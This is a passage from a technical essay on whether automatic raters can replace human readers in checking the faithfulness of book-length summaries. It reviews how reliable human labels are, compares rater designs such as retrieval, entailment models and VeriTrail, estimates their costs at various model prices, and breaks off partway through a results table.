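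The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. A model with neutral instructions might mislead people less. Retrieved passages worked well here, but the articles were short, and three passages from a 400-page inquiry would often leave out the evidence. Readers with the full article were the most accurate on answers that listed or summarized several points, which are the answers most like the claims in a summary.

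The crowdworkers for *UniSumEval*, who saw a program's verdict while they judged, also accepted wrong verdicts despite the attention checks. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, later had two specialists recheck 624 of the labeled sentences. The original labels had a balanced accuracy of 80%, and 95% of the wrong ones matched the program's suggestion. Three workers who all follow the same wrong suggestion will agree, so measuring their agreement won't reveal the problem.

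For their own dataset, Min and colleagues had one model argue that each sentence was faithful and another argue that it wasn't. A third model reviewed the arguments and offered a tentative label. Human labels made with this help had a balanced accuracy of 93%. This is a large improvement, but the two datasets contained different summaries, so the debate may not explain all of it.

A more controlled study gives less reason to think the debate helped. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of assistance on people checking AI-written sentences against the web. It focused on 280 sentences that its fact-checking model was unsure about. Opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, possibly because people ignored them. The only assistance that clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%, was search results and quoted evidence without any reasoning or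 verdict from the model.

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. By a later round, the pool of raters had become more accurate without help through practice, and evidence no longer improved their results. Giving them the model's full output, including its confidence, made their results worse.

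All these people were crowdworkers or members of the public. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowdworkers drifted toward a model's suggestions, but left open whether experts would resist them better. Someone who has read the whole book may be harder to mislead, but none of these studies tested such readers.

One safeguard is to withhold the model's label until the annotator has decided. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, saw the model's labels only after entering their own, and those labels sometimes revealed things they had overlooked. For *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators worked with highlighted source sentences but no suggested labels. In difficult cases they could consult language models, but they had to ask at least three before deciding. Both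 arrangements protect the human judgment but slow the work. An annotator who must decide before seeing the model's answer still has to read the source and check every claim, so the model can improve the labels but can't make them much cheaper.

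## How far human labels can serve as the standard

Researchers test an automatic rater by comparing its labels with human ones, so mistakes in the human labels distort the result. Careful readers agree with each other fairly well, even on whole books. But they can miss the same errors, and then their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

### How closely readers agree

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of rating the same 120 summaries. Three people gave each summary a single score. Three others labeled it clause by clause, and each person's score was the share of clauses they accepted. The table shows the average standard deviation of the three scores on a 100-point scale.

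| Summaries | One score per summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with the models kept from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Rating clause by clause gives more consistent scores, but some of that consistency comes from averaging alone. If one reader rejects the third and seventh of 24 clauses and another rejects the tenth and fifteenth, both give a score of 92% even though they disagree about four clauses. Matching scores may be enough for ranking summarizers, but testing whether a rater finds particular errors requires readers who flag the same claims.

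Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors is more informative here. Readers without highlights agreed with each other at a Fleiss kappa (a kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.71. The planted errors were negations and changed names or other entities, which are probably easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

The evidence for books is thin. Kim and colleagues hired second readers for two novels, who labeled 115 claims and agreed with the first readers on 91.3% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.62, because chance would have produced about 77% agreement. With so few claims, the true agreement rate could easily be from 85% to 95%.

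Kim and colleagues also checked whether each reader labeled claims consistently. They compared claims that appeared, in different wording, in both the first and last summaries a reader checked. The labels matched in all 46 pairs. This makes careless guessing unlikely, but a reader who misremembers a plot point will mislabel claims about it both times.

### The score a perfect rater would get

Agreement of 91.3% sounds high, but when errors are rare, it can leave a lot of noise in the labels. Suppose that there are only two labels, that each reader mislabels a share e of claims, that the two readers err independently, and that they are as likely to reject a faithful claim as to accept an unfaithful one. They then disagree whenever exactly one of them errs:

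2 × e × (1 − e) = 0.087, so e ≈ 0.046

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are truly unfaithful, and a rater that is always right is scored against the labels of one of these readers. The reader flags about 95 of the 100 unfaithful claims and wrongly flags about 41 of the 900 faithful ones, 136 in all. The rater flags exactly the 100 unfaithful claims, and 95 of its flags match the reader's. Its measured precision is therefore 95%, its detection rate is 95 / 136 ≈ 70%, and its F1 on unfaithful claims is 2 × 95 / (100 + 136) ≈ 0.81.

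The ceiling falls as summarizers improve:

| Claims that are truly unfaithful | F1 of a perfect rater |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.46 |

The symmetry assumption probably overstates how often Kim and colleagues' readers were wrong. In the seven books used to test raters, readers marked 69 of 723 claims unfaithful. If they wrongly rejected 4.6% of faithful claims, about 31 of those 69 labels would be mistakes, which is hard to believe because readers had to justify their rejections. Some of the disagreements may also have been over the "partial support" label, which the rater tests left out. Even under the symmetry assumption, the ceiling for these seven books would be about 0.70, so noise of this kind can't fully explain the best rater's score of 0.58.

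A perfect rater also loses points when readers miss errors but never raise false alarms. If readers overlook three in ten unfaithful claims, three in ten of the rater's correct flags count as false alarms, and its F1 is 0.82.

Assuming that the two readers err independently makes their labels look more reliable than they are. If both overlook the same error, they agree, and the 91.3% includes this as a success. Finding such errors requires a check other than comparing the two readers' labels.

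### Errors that agreeing readers miss

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used several methods to check the same 96 summaries for consistency with their source stories. They collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had three language models summarize each one. The stories averaged 767 words, so a reader could finish one in a few minutes.

The share of summaries that passed depended heavily on who judged them. Four crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each summary and passed 97% of them, four freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%. After this trial, the team stopped using Mechanical Turk and compared three procedures.

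- **Annotators.** Three Upwork freelancers labeled every sentence. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Experts.** Three of the researchers labeled each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they all gave the same label.
- **Hybrid.** GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary. Three new freelancers accepted or rejected each suggestion in writing, then labeled the summary.

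The annotators had a Fleiss kappa of 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign of excellent labels. Although the experts all agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussion, they went on to find 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had passed. They also missed 11 that the annotators had caught.

To build a better standard, Subbiah and colleagues labeled a summary unfaithful if either the annotators or the experts had. They then reviewed the hybrid group's objections and added the valid ones. The share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5% under the annotators' labels to 37.5%, so 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error.

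| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Missed | Found by this procedure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| Experts | 43 | 17 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 10 | 6 |

The annotators agreed almost perfectly but still missed 42% of the unfaithful summaries. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then cuts out her heart to eat it. The annotators accepted a summary that described a protagonist who dreams of finding love. The experts missed the wrong pronoun for a male narrator in one summary. Only the hybrid group noticed that a summary had merged a man who turns a woman down with his husband, who insults her.

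The hybrid procedure found the most errors, but it also wrongly marked 15 of the 36 faithful summaries as unfaithful. In one case, GPT-4 suggested that a character was not the victim of a curse because it had been aimed at her father. The freelancers accepted this suggestion, although she suffers from the curse throughout the story.

The expanded labels may still contain mistakes. The team kept every failure from the first two procedures, so the labels could include wrong rejections by the annotators, and any error that all three procedures missed counts as faithful. The labels also can't be used to score the experts fairly, because the experts helped create them. But they show how incomplete labels can make a rater look more accurate than it is. Against the annotators' labels alone, the best automatic method appeared about as accurate as the experts.

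Nobody has run this comparison on whole books. Kim and colleagues' readers had to find evidence for each claim, which should have made them more careful than annotators who only tick boxes. But they worked partly from memory, and their sources were over a hundred times as long.

### Passing a summary that is mostly right

A reader may also notice an error and pass the summary anyway because the rest is fine. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias and looked for it in four benchmarks that give one label to each summary or other generated text. They had five open-weight language models label every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then calculated the mean and minimum of these labels for each text. The minimum is the score under the every-claim rule, since it is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful. If annotators apply that rule, their labels should correlate better with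 the minimum than with the mean.

They often correlated better with the mean. The researchers then reviewed up to 25 texts per benchmark that had a "faithful" label but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. They agreed with the models on between 50% and 89% of the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Models for which the mean fitted better | "Faithful" texts with a sentence flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
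|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly not summaries) | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm (reports, papers, news and meetings) | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (news summaries) | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The clearest result comes from HaluEval, but it isn't evidence about human annotators. HaluEval's "faithful" texts are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, and its unfaithful ones are altered versions. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator in its survey of benchmarks. The 24 confirmed errors show that reference summaries can be unfaithful, but no human had judged those summaries faithful.

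Inaccurate models could also produce this pattern, because one wrong flag lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their test works on AggreFact-CNN only if the models mislabel fewer than 17.5% of sentences. They estimated error rates of 12% to 16%. They write that the confidence intervals also stay below the threshold, but their table shows intervals reaching 22% to 26%. On AggreFact-Other, the reviewer set aside more than half of the sampled sentences as unclear or fragments.

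DiverSumm is the benchmark closest to long-document summarization, but it provides the weakest evidence, with a split result and five confirmed errors. The reviewers were also the researchers, and they could tell which sentences all five models had flagged.

Even a strong correlation with the mean wouldn't prove that people average. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule, failing any summary with an error, but overlooks each error half the time. A summary with one error then passes 50% of the time and one with three errors 12.5% of the time, so the labels follow the number of errors much as an average would. The confirmed errors show that people pass faulty texts, but not whether they noticed the faults. Either explanation has much the same effect on testing a rater, because a rater that catches a single bad sentence is marked down if the annotator passed the summary.

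Labeling smaller units reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two datasets with a human label for each sentence, splitting the sentences into smaller statements. The mean again fitted better for all five models on both datasets. In the manual check, 9 of 20 suspicious sentences contained an error. One described a resolution as having passed unanimously, when the source recorded only that the ayes had it.

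### Mistakes and differences of interpretation

Every disagreement so far has had a right answer. Once someone points out that the narrator eats his valentine's heart, nobody defends the summary. Other disagreements remain after both readers have seen all the evidence. Suppose a summary of the bridge inquiry says that the council delayed the closure to avoid embarrassment. The findings might include a nervous email from the press office and a budget dispute that also explains the delay. Two careful readers could disagree about whether these findings support the claim.

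Claims about novels often depend on this kind of judgment. One summary in Kim and colleagues' study said that a character was torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past actions. The annotator rejected this claim because the character didn't seem to make any real effort to confront them. Another reader might have found enough remorse in the same scenes to accept it. Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims and classed about 7% as resting on subjective reasoning. About 8% concerned characters' inner thoughts and feelings, and 11% concerned themes, structure or other features of the whole book.

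These shares probably understate the problem, because readers could label doubtful claims "partial support" or "can't verify." Kim and colleagues considered those labels more subjective and left them out of their rater tests. They cover about 15% of all claims, roughly twice as many as the plainly unfaithful ones. Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore commentary on a story's themes, and dropped stories that the team found too ambiguous to agree on. So neither study shows how well a rater handles the claims readers are most likely to disagree about.

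A clearer rule can settle some disagreements. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from summaries of fairly short texts, with a separate category for sentences that the source supports only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, the source said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament. A reader would accept this only if they knew that the winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of sentences fell into this category, and another 15% were plainly unfaithful. The strict definition used here counts both as errors, so the error rate would be about 24%.

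Fewer than 1% of the sentences had several readings that led to different labels. Such sentences are presumably more common with novels than with short factual texts. A single "correct" label hides the disagreement over them, and a rater that chooses a label that fits another reading hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### When a rater disagrees with the human label

An automatic rater's disagreement with a human label can be a reason to check the label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had a group of language models relabel examples from four datasets, including news summaries collected by Maynez and colleagues. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models and the human labels disagreed, without seeing either label. On the news summaries, the models disagreed with 39% of the human labels. The researchers sided with the models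 on 17% of all the labels, or somewhat fewer than half of the disagreements. The models did better when their confidence was high. Across the four datasets, more than two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with at over 95% confidence turned out to be human errors.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) allowed for a third outcome. They started with 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and reviewed 344 in which at least one model disputed the human label with apparently sound reasoning.

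| Outcome | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

These proportions are biased in the models' favor, because other models had already filtered out disputes with weak reasoning and the reviewers read the model's argument before deciding. Subbiah and colleagues' hybrid group shows how persuasive a wrong argument can be. Still, correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases changed which raters looked best. MiniCheck, a small specialized rater, dropped from second to fifth out of nine.

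Sometimes an automatic rater disagrees with a human annotator because it is stricter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of the claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers thought it was applying their rule against overstatement to borderline cases that the annotator had let pass. Reviewing such cases one by one won't help until someone decides how much overstatement to allow.

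Discussion resolves many of the remaining disputes. Nahum and colleagues' two experts agreed on 75.7% of examples when they worked separately and on 93.2% after discussing their differences. The disputes that remain are good candidates for an "ambiguous" label. The adjudicator of a long-document summary also has to know the source. A rater can save the adjudicator hours of searching by quoting a passage that contradicts the claim, but it has nothing to quote when it flags a claim because it found no support.

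The result also depends on which labels are reviewed. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical researchers sent adjudicators 402 sections on which human annotators had disagreed, and another 389 on which at least one annotator had disagreed with GPT-5. The adjudicators found errors in most of the combined pool. Reviewing only the disagreements between human annotators would have left out nearly half of that pool.

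Reviewing only the labels that differ from a model's favors the model. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so every correction moved the labels toward the models and could only raise their combined score. Any error that both the people and the models missed stayed in the data as a faithful example. To estimate how many such errors remain, adjudicators also need to check a random sample of the claims that both the people and the models accepted.

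## How automatic raters work and what they cost

The third premise in the case for replacement is that automatic raters cost much less than people. This depends largely on how much of the document a rater reads to check each claim. Some raters read the whole document and others read about 1% of it, but a rater that reads less can miss the evidence for or against a claim.

A claim about Emilia Hart's novel *Weyward*, which is about 129,000 tokens long, can illustrate the main designs of automatic raters. The claim, from a model's summary, is that the book tells the interconnected stories of three women named Altha, Violet and Kate. It is faithful, but Metropolitansky and Larson, who used it to test a rater, note that the evidence linking the women is subtle and scattered across the whole story.

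### Giving the model the whole document

The simplest rater is a language model prompted with the whole book and one claim to judge whether the claim is true or false according to the text. Kim and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. For the *Weyward* claim, the model would receive every scene that connects the three women.

If the source fits in the model's context window (the most text it can process at once), the model receives all the evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson also used a collection of 1,479 news articles that was too long for GPT-4.1 Mini's window of about a million tokens. For each claim, they shuffled the articles and included as many as would fit, usually about 80%. A claim supported only by the omitted articles would look unsupported.

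Medical records can be longer still. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates questions about hospital patients from their past notes. For at least one question, the earliest relevant fact was more than seven million tokens back.

Even when everything fits, a model can overlook a passage, and a one-word answer doesn't show which passages it relied on.

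### Retrieving a few passages

A cheaper rater first searches the book for passages that resemble the claim, then shows the model only those. Kim and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that favors passages sharing rare words with the claim. They split each book into passages of up to 256 tokens and kept the best five for each claim, so the model saw at most 1,280 tokens, about 1% of *Weyward*.

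For the *Weyward* claim, this search would probably return scenes that mention Altha, Violet or Kate by name. A scene that reveals a connection between them might refer to one of them only as "she" and rank much lower. The model could then confirm that the three women exist, but not that their stories are connected.

Other programs search by meaning. They convert the claim and each passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and return the closest passages. Metropolitansky and Larson gave GPT-4o the 15 closest chunks of about 2,000 tokens each, which together equal roughly a quarter of an average novel. Retrieving this much text is less likely to miss the evidence than retrieving five BM25 passages, but the model has to read 24 times as much.

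Neither kind of search can show that an event is missing from the book. One summary in Kim and colleagues' data describes a confrontation that never happens. A search for it returns the most similar scenes, and the model has to rate the claim without seeing the rest of the book.

### Scoring chunks with a small model

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. AlignScore, which is widely used, has 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it is tiny by current language-model standards. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, which gives about 370 chunks for *Weyward*, and estimates the probability that each chunk implies the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson averaged the *k* highest probabilities and accepted the claim if the average reached a threshold. On novels, AlignScore did best with *k* set to 1, which means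 a claim was accepted if the probability for any single chunk reached the threshold.

This works for a claim that one paragraph can prove, such as "Altha is accused of the murder of John Milburn," but not for the claim about the three women, because no 350-token chunk is likely to connect them all. Averaging over more chunks doesn't help, since several chunks that each prove part of a claim can all have low probabilities.

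MiniCheck works the same way but can use much longer chunks. The version that Metropolitansky and Larson tested has seven billion parameters and reads about 32,000 tokens at a time, so it would split *Weyward* into four or five chunks. A chunk that long could easily contain scenes about all three women. But if one half of a connection is in the opening chapters and the other half is near the end, no chunk contains both.

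INFUSE ranks every sentence in the source by how strongly the sentence implies the claim or the claim implies the sentence. It then adds the top-ranked sentences to a set one at a time, and stops when the set starts to look less relevant to the claim. This lets it combine sentences from different chapters, which AlignScore can't do. However, it takes each sentence out of context, and a sentence like "She was her great-aunt" proves little if nothing identifies the two women.

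### Tracing a claim through earlier summaries

Metropolitansky and Larson's own program, VeriTrail, takes advantage of the way models often summarize books. In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes each chunk of the book, merges groups of these summaries, then merges the results into the final summary. If the developer has kept all the intermediate summaries, a rater can follow a claim back through them. For the *Weyward* claim, VeriTrail would go through these steps:

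1. A language model splits the claim into parts: the book tells the stories of Altha, Violet and Kate, and those stories are interconnected.
2. The program numbers the sentences in the summaries that went into the final one. The model picks the sentences that strongly imply that any part of the claim is true or false, and writes a short account of them. The program ignores any sentence number that doesn't exist, so the evidence can't include invented quotations.
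3. The model judges the whole claim on this evidence as "fully supported," "not fully supported" or "inconclusive." If it found no evidence in step 2, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported."
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 one level further down, first with the summaries of individual chunks and then with the chunks themselves. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it opens the material behind everything it has just checked. After either of the other verdicts, it opens only the material behind the summaries that supplied evidence.
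5. It stops when it has checked the relevant text of the book, or after *q* "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

The user chooses *q*. With *q* = 1, the program rejects a claim at the first negative verdict, possibly without checking the original text. With *q* = 3, the maximum for these book summaries, it always checks at least some of the original text. A low *q* costs less, but the program may reject a claim that the book supports but the intermediate summaries leave out.

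VeriTrail got the *Weyward* claim wrong. The model found clear evidence of three narratives but no strong evidence that they were interconnected. Metropolitansky and Larson thought a single round of evidence selection was unlikely to find all the connections.

The program can also lose evidence when it divides the text into prompts, which held up to 40 sentences each in the experiments. A sentence with "he" may look irrelevant if the person's name is in the previous prompt. The model can miss context even when it finds the right sentence. In one news example, it selected a line about falling sales but not the heading several lines earlier that named the region. Once the program has accepted a claim at one level, it never returns to the summaries that supplied no evidence, even if the text they summarize contradicts the claim.

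In return, the developer learns where an error probably came from. Of the errors that VeriTrail correctly detected in book summaries, it attributed 20% to the summaries of single chunks, 47% to the first round of merging and 32% to the final merge. These are the program's own attributions, but a developer could use them to decide which step to fix first.

This requires the intermediate summaries, which people don't always save. Kim and colleagues hadn't saved all of theirs, so Metropolitansky and Larson had to generate new summaries for 22 of the books. If a model summarizes a book directly, there are no intermediate summaries to trace, and VeriTrail selects evidence from the book.

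### What whole-book checking cost in 2024

When a rater reads the whole document for every claim, the bill is roughly:

cost = claims × document tokens × price per token

To save money, Kim and colleagues tested their raters on only 723 claims about seven books, which averaged 98,000 tokens each. Checking each claim separately meant processing about 71 million tokens (723 × 98,000). Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Opus, so the expected cost was about $1,063. The researchers reported spending roughly $1,070 on Claude 3 Opus and $720 on GPT-4 Turbo.

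Checking each claim cost $1.48 with Claude 3 Opus and $1.00 with GPT-4 Turbo. The claims came from 35 summaries, so checking a summary cost about $31 with Claude 3 Opus and $21 with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with $40 for a person who had already read the book. Writing all 130 summaries cost $288, or $2.22 each. Checking cost far more than writing because this kind of rater processes the whole book again for every claim, while a model processes it about once to summarize it.

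The $31 figure understates the rater's cost. The test left out partially supported and unverifiable claims, which a real check would have to include. The seven books were also shorter than average. At the full dataset's averages of 24.3 claims per summary and 121,000 tokens per book, Claude 3 Opus would have cost about $44 per summary, slightly more than the human reader. Premise 3 was therefore false in early 2024 for the best rater Kim and colleagues tested, at least compared with people who didn't need to be paid for reading.

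### The same job at current prices

Prices have fallen since then, though not dramatically for the leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10. Anthropic charges $1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens, which is longer than any of the 26 books but shorter than many official inquiries. Processing the same 71 million tokens would cost $567 with Fable 5.2, $709 with GPT-6 Astra and $71 with Haiku 4.5.

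Caching reduces these bills much further. The provider stores the processed book after the first claim and charges a lower price each time the rater reuses it:

cost per book = tokens × storage price + (claims − 1) × tokens × reuse price

For Haiku 4.5, storing text costs $1.25 per million tokens and each reuse costs $0.10 per million. For GPT-6 Astra, the prices are $12.50 and $1. For Fable 5.2, reuse costs $0.20 and storage presumably costs $10, since Anthropic charges 25% more than the input price for storage with its other models. The average book in Kim and colleagues' test had about 103 claims across its five summaries. With Fable 5.2, storing the book would cost $0.98 and reusing it 102 times would cost $2.00, compared with $81 for sending it again with every claim.

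The table gives the price per summary of reading the books for the 35 summaries in the test. In the last column, the rater receives all of a summary's claims in one prompt, without caching.

| Model | Book sent with every claim | Book cached, claims checked separately | All claims in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | $31 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | $21 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $20.30 | $2.25 | $0.98 |
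| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.20 | $0.60 | $0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2.03 | $0.23 | $0.10 |

These are estimates, partly because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Caching cuts the price by 89% to 96%. It also narrows the price gap between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 4.5 from a factor of eight to less than three, which makes it harder to justify using the weaker model.

Several summaries can share the cost of storing the book, just as they can share the cost of paying a person to read it. If the rater checked only one summary of each book, the price with Fable 5.2 would rise from $0.60 to about $1.37. Anthropic sells storage for five minutes or an hour, so the rater has to check the claims in quick succession. Anthropic also halves its prices for batch jobs, including those for cached text.

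The table excludes the cost of the model's output. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens, a 500-token explanation of each verdict adds about $0.41 per summary. Writing 2,000 tokens per claim adds $1.65, nearly three times the cost of reading the cached book. With caching, a developer can save more by shortening the model's explanations than by giving it less of the book to read.

The saving is much larger for professional documents. The 400-page bridge inquiry would be about 160,000 tokens. Checking 24 claims against it with Fable 5.2 would cost about $31 without caching and $2.30 with it, plus about $0.50 for short explanations. Paying one engineer or lawyer to check them would cost about $1,060.

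### Judging all the claims at once

Putting all of a summary's claims into one prompt is the cheapest option in the table for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For Fable 5.2, checking the claims separately with caching is slightly cheaper. Caching the book and grouping the claims would lower Fable 5.2's cost to about $0.21 per summary, at which point writing the explanations would cost more than reading the book.

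It is unclear whether grouping claims makes the verdicts worse. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on summaries of book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens. The researchers planted errors in about half of the summaries, then gave GPT-4o mini each chapter with its summary and asked for a single verdict. They also ran RefChecker, a program that had the same model extract the claims and check them one by one. The single prompt was about five times as fast and slightly more accurate (57% balanced accuracy against 54%).

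Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the comparison is weak evidence about better models. With the single prompt, the model also had to decide only whether the summary contained an error, not which claims were wrong. Labeling 24 claims about a novel in one pass might be harder. If a summary confuses two characters throughout, a model given the resulting claims together might treat each as evidence for the others.

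### What the other designs cost

Metropolitansky and Larson reported each design's cost per claim in their tests. The table shows some of their results for novels and for the collection of news articles. For the news articles, the claims came from answers to questions about the news.

| Rater | Novels | News collection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source, GPT-4.1 Mini | $0.06 | $0.54 |
| Whole source, Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.38 | $3.37 |
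| 15 retrieved chunks, GPT-4o | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| VeriTrail with DeepSeek-V3, *q* = 1 | $0.06 | $0.12 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Human annotators | $1.65 | $2.41 |

On novels, VeriTrail with GPT-4o cost more than twice as much as having Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole book. It checked only 38% of the chunks and summaries on average at *q* = 1, but its prompts require the model to write out its reasoning about each relevant sentence. On the news collection, it checked 1% or less of more than 114,000 pieces of text and cost well under half as much as Gemini at *q* = 1. Tracing therefore saves money mainly when the source is very large or the model is cheap.

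The human price for news is misleading because Metropolitansky and Larson divided the $1,350 they spent by 560 claims, although four paid annotators had labeled each claim. A single label cost about $0.60, less than a third of the price of VeriTrail with GPT-4o at *q* = 3. However, the annotators had a much easier search because they saw only the nine or ten articles about the relevant story, while VeriTrail had to search material from all 1,479.

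Retrieval also saves the most money on long sources. Cahoon and colleagues estimated that giving Claude Opus 4.7 only the 50 most relevant documents, or about 50,000 tokens, would cut the cost of their 508 questions by $837, or 86%. That implies a drop from about $1.90 to $0.27 per question. The models were answering questions about patients, not checking claims, but the savings from using fewer tokens are calculated the same way.

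Small entailment models have no token price, so their cost is processor time. Metropolitansky and Larson ran AlignScore for 12 hours and INFUSE for 24 hours on an Nvidia A10G processor, and MiniCheck for 20 hours on a faster A100. At assumed rents of $1 an hour for the A10G and $2 for the A100, the runs would cost $12, $24 and $40 respectively. If those hours cover all 1,294 claims in both datasets, the cost is about one to three cents per claim.

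The programs must have spent most of that time on the news collection, because they compared each news claim with every article. If running time grows in proportion to the text, checking one claim against a 98,000-token novel with these programs would cost about half a cent or less. With Haiku 4.5, it costs about one cent if the book is cached. Small models used to be far cheaper than prompted language models, but for a single novel the difference is now perhaps half a cent per claim.

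Small models are still much faster, which matters to a service that has to check an answer before showing it to a user. Liu, Halder and colleagues built one that learns to combine evidence from different chunks instead of relying on the single best chunk. It processed about 19 chapter summaries a second, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o mini, but they had to train it on 5,653 examples of the same kind of text.

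In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read up to 32,000 tokens in one pass and mark the unsupported words in an answer. It takes 63 milliseconds on a 24,000-token input. An earlier type of checker, limited to 8,000 tokens, had to cut off part of the input in 95% of their tests. It found 6% of the errors, while the new model found 55%. *Weyward* is four times as long as the new model can read in one pass, so someone checking a summary of it would still have to divide the book and risk splitting up the evidence.

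### What the token bill leaves out

Kim and colleagues spent about $8 splitting their 130 summaries into claims, or about six cents per summary. Six cents is negligible next to a $31 checking bill, but it is a quarter of the cost of reading the cached book with Haiku 4.5. This step may also require human labor, since Metropolitansky and Larson removed redundant claims by hand.

Someone also has to write and test the prompts. When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced VeriTrail's long instructions for reaching a verdict with the short true-or-false prompt from Kim and colleagues' study, the detection rate fell from 81% to 56% on novels and from 90% to 43% on news, though false alarms fell too. Because the choice of prompt can change the results this much, a developer needs to test more than one. Testing ten prompts on the 723 claims would cost about $210 with Fable 5.2 and caching, excluding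 output, and the developer's time would probably cost more.

Entailment models don't need prompts, but users still have to choose their settings. For AlignScore, Metropolitansky and Larson tried 75 combinations of *k* and the threshold on each dataset and reported the best one, which they could identify only because they already had human labels for the claims.

Human labels are the largest remaining cost. Estimating a rater's detection rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 unfaithful claims. If 10% of claims are unfaithful, people have to label about 1,000 claims to find that many, which costs $1,650 at Kim and colleagues' price of $1.65 per claim. If only 2% are unfaithful, they have to label about 5,000, which costs $8,250. Checking an automatic system's output can also take a lot of expert time. Cahoon and colleagues had fifteen physicians review 675 generated questions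 and answers against 14 criteria, with two physicians for each.

If a rater has to be validated on 1,000 labeled claims, people must check about 41 summaries by hand, and the rater saves money only on summaries beyond those. A team comparing two models on 26 books has 52 summaries to check, which would cost $2,080 with human readers. Using such a rater instead would save very little.

For the team with 20 checkpoints and 520 summaries, human checking would cost $20,800. Fable 5.2 would cost about $2.25 per summary, including storage of the book each time and short explanations, or $1,170 for all 520. Validation would add $1,650, for a total of about $2,800. Published labels would save most of the validation cost, but they cover only older summarizers.

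## How well automatic raters find errors in long documents

The fourth premise is that automatic raters' verdicts come close enough to a sound standard. Early work on books was encouraging for coherence but not for faithfulness. For *BooookScore* (2023), Chang, Lo and colleagues used a language model instead of people to look for coherence errors in book summaries, and reported saving $15,000 and 500 hours. Their rater did not need the books, because coherence can be judged from the summary alone. Kim and colleagues built similar raters for faithfulness the following year, and none of them reliably found the errors.

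Those raters used models from early 2024. A more elaborate design from 2025 did much better on similar books. Today's models are stronger still, but there is little evidence on how well they catch real errors in book summaries.

### What the 2024 raters caught

Of the 723 claims in Kim and colleagues' test, readers had marked 69 unfaithful and 654 faithful. The paper gives two F1 scores for each rater, one for each label. If a rater judged every claim, these scores and the two totals are enough to calculate how many unfaithful claims it caught.

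| Rater | What it read | Errors caught, of 69 | False alarms, of 654 | Precision | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Only the claim | 55 | 534 | 9% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the readers | 57 | 315 | 15% | 0.26 |
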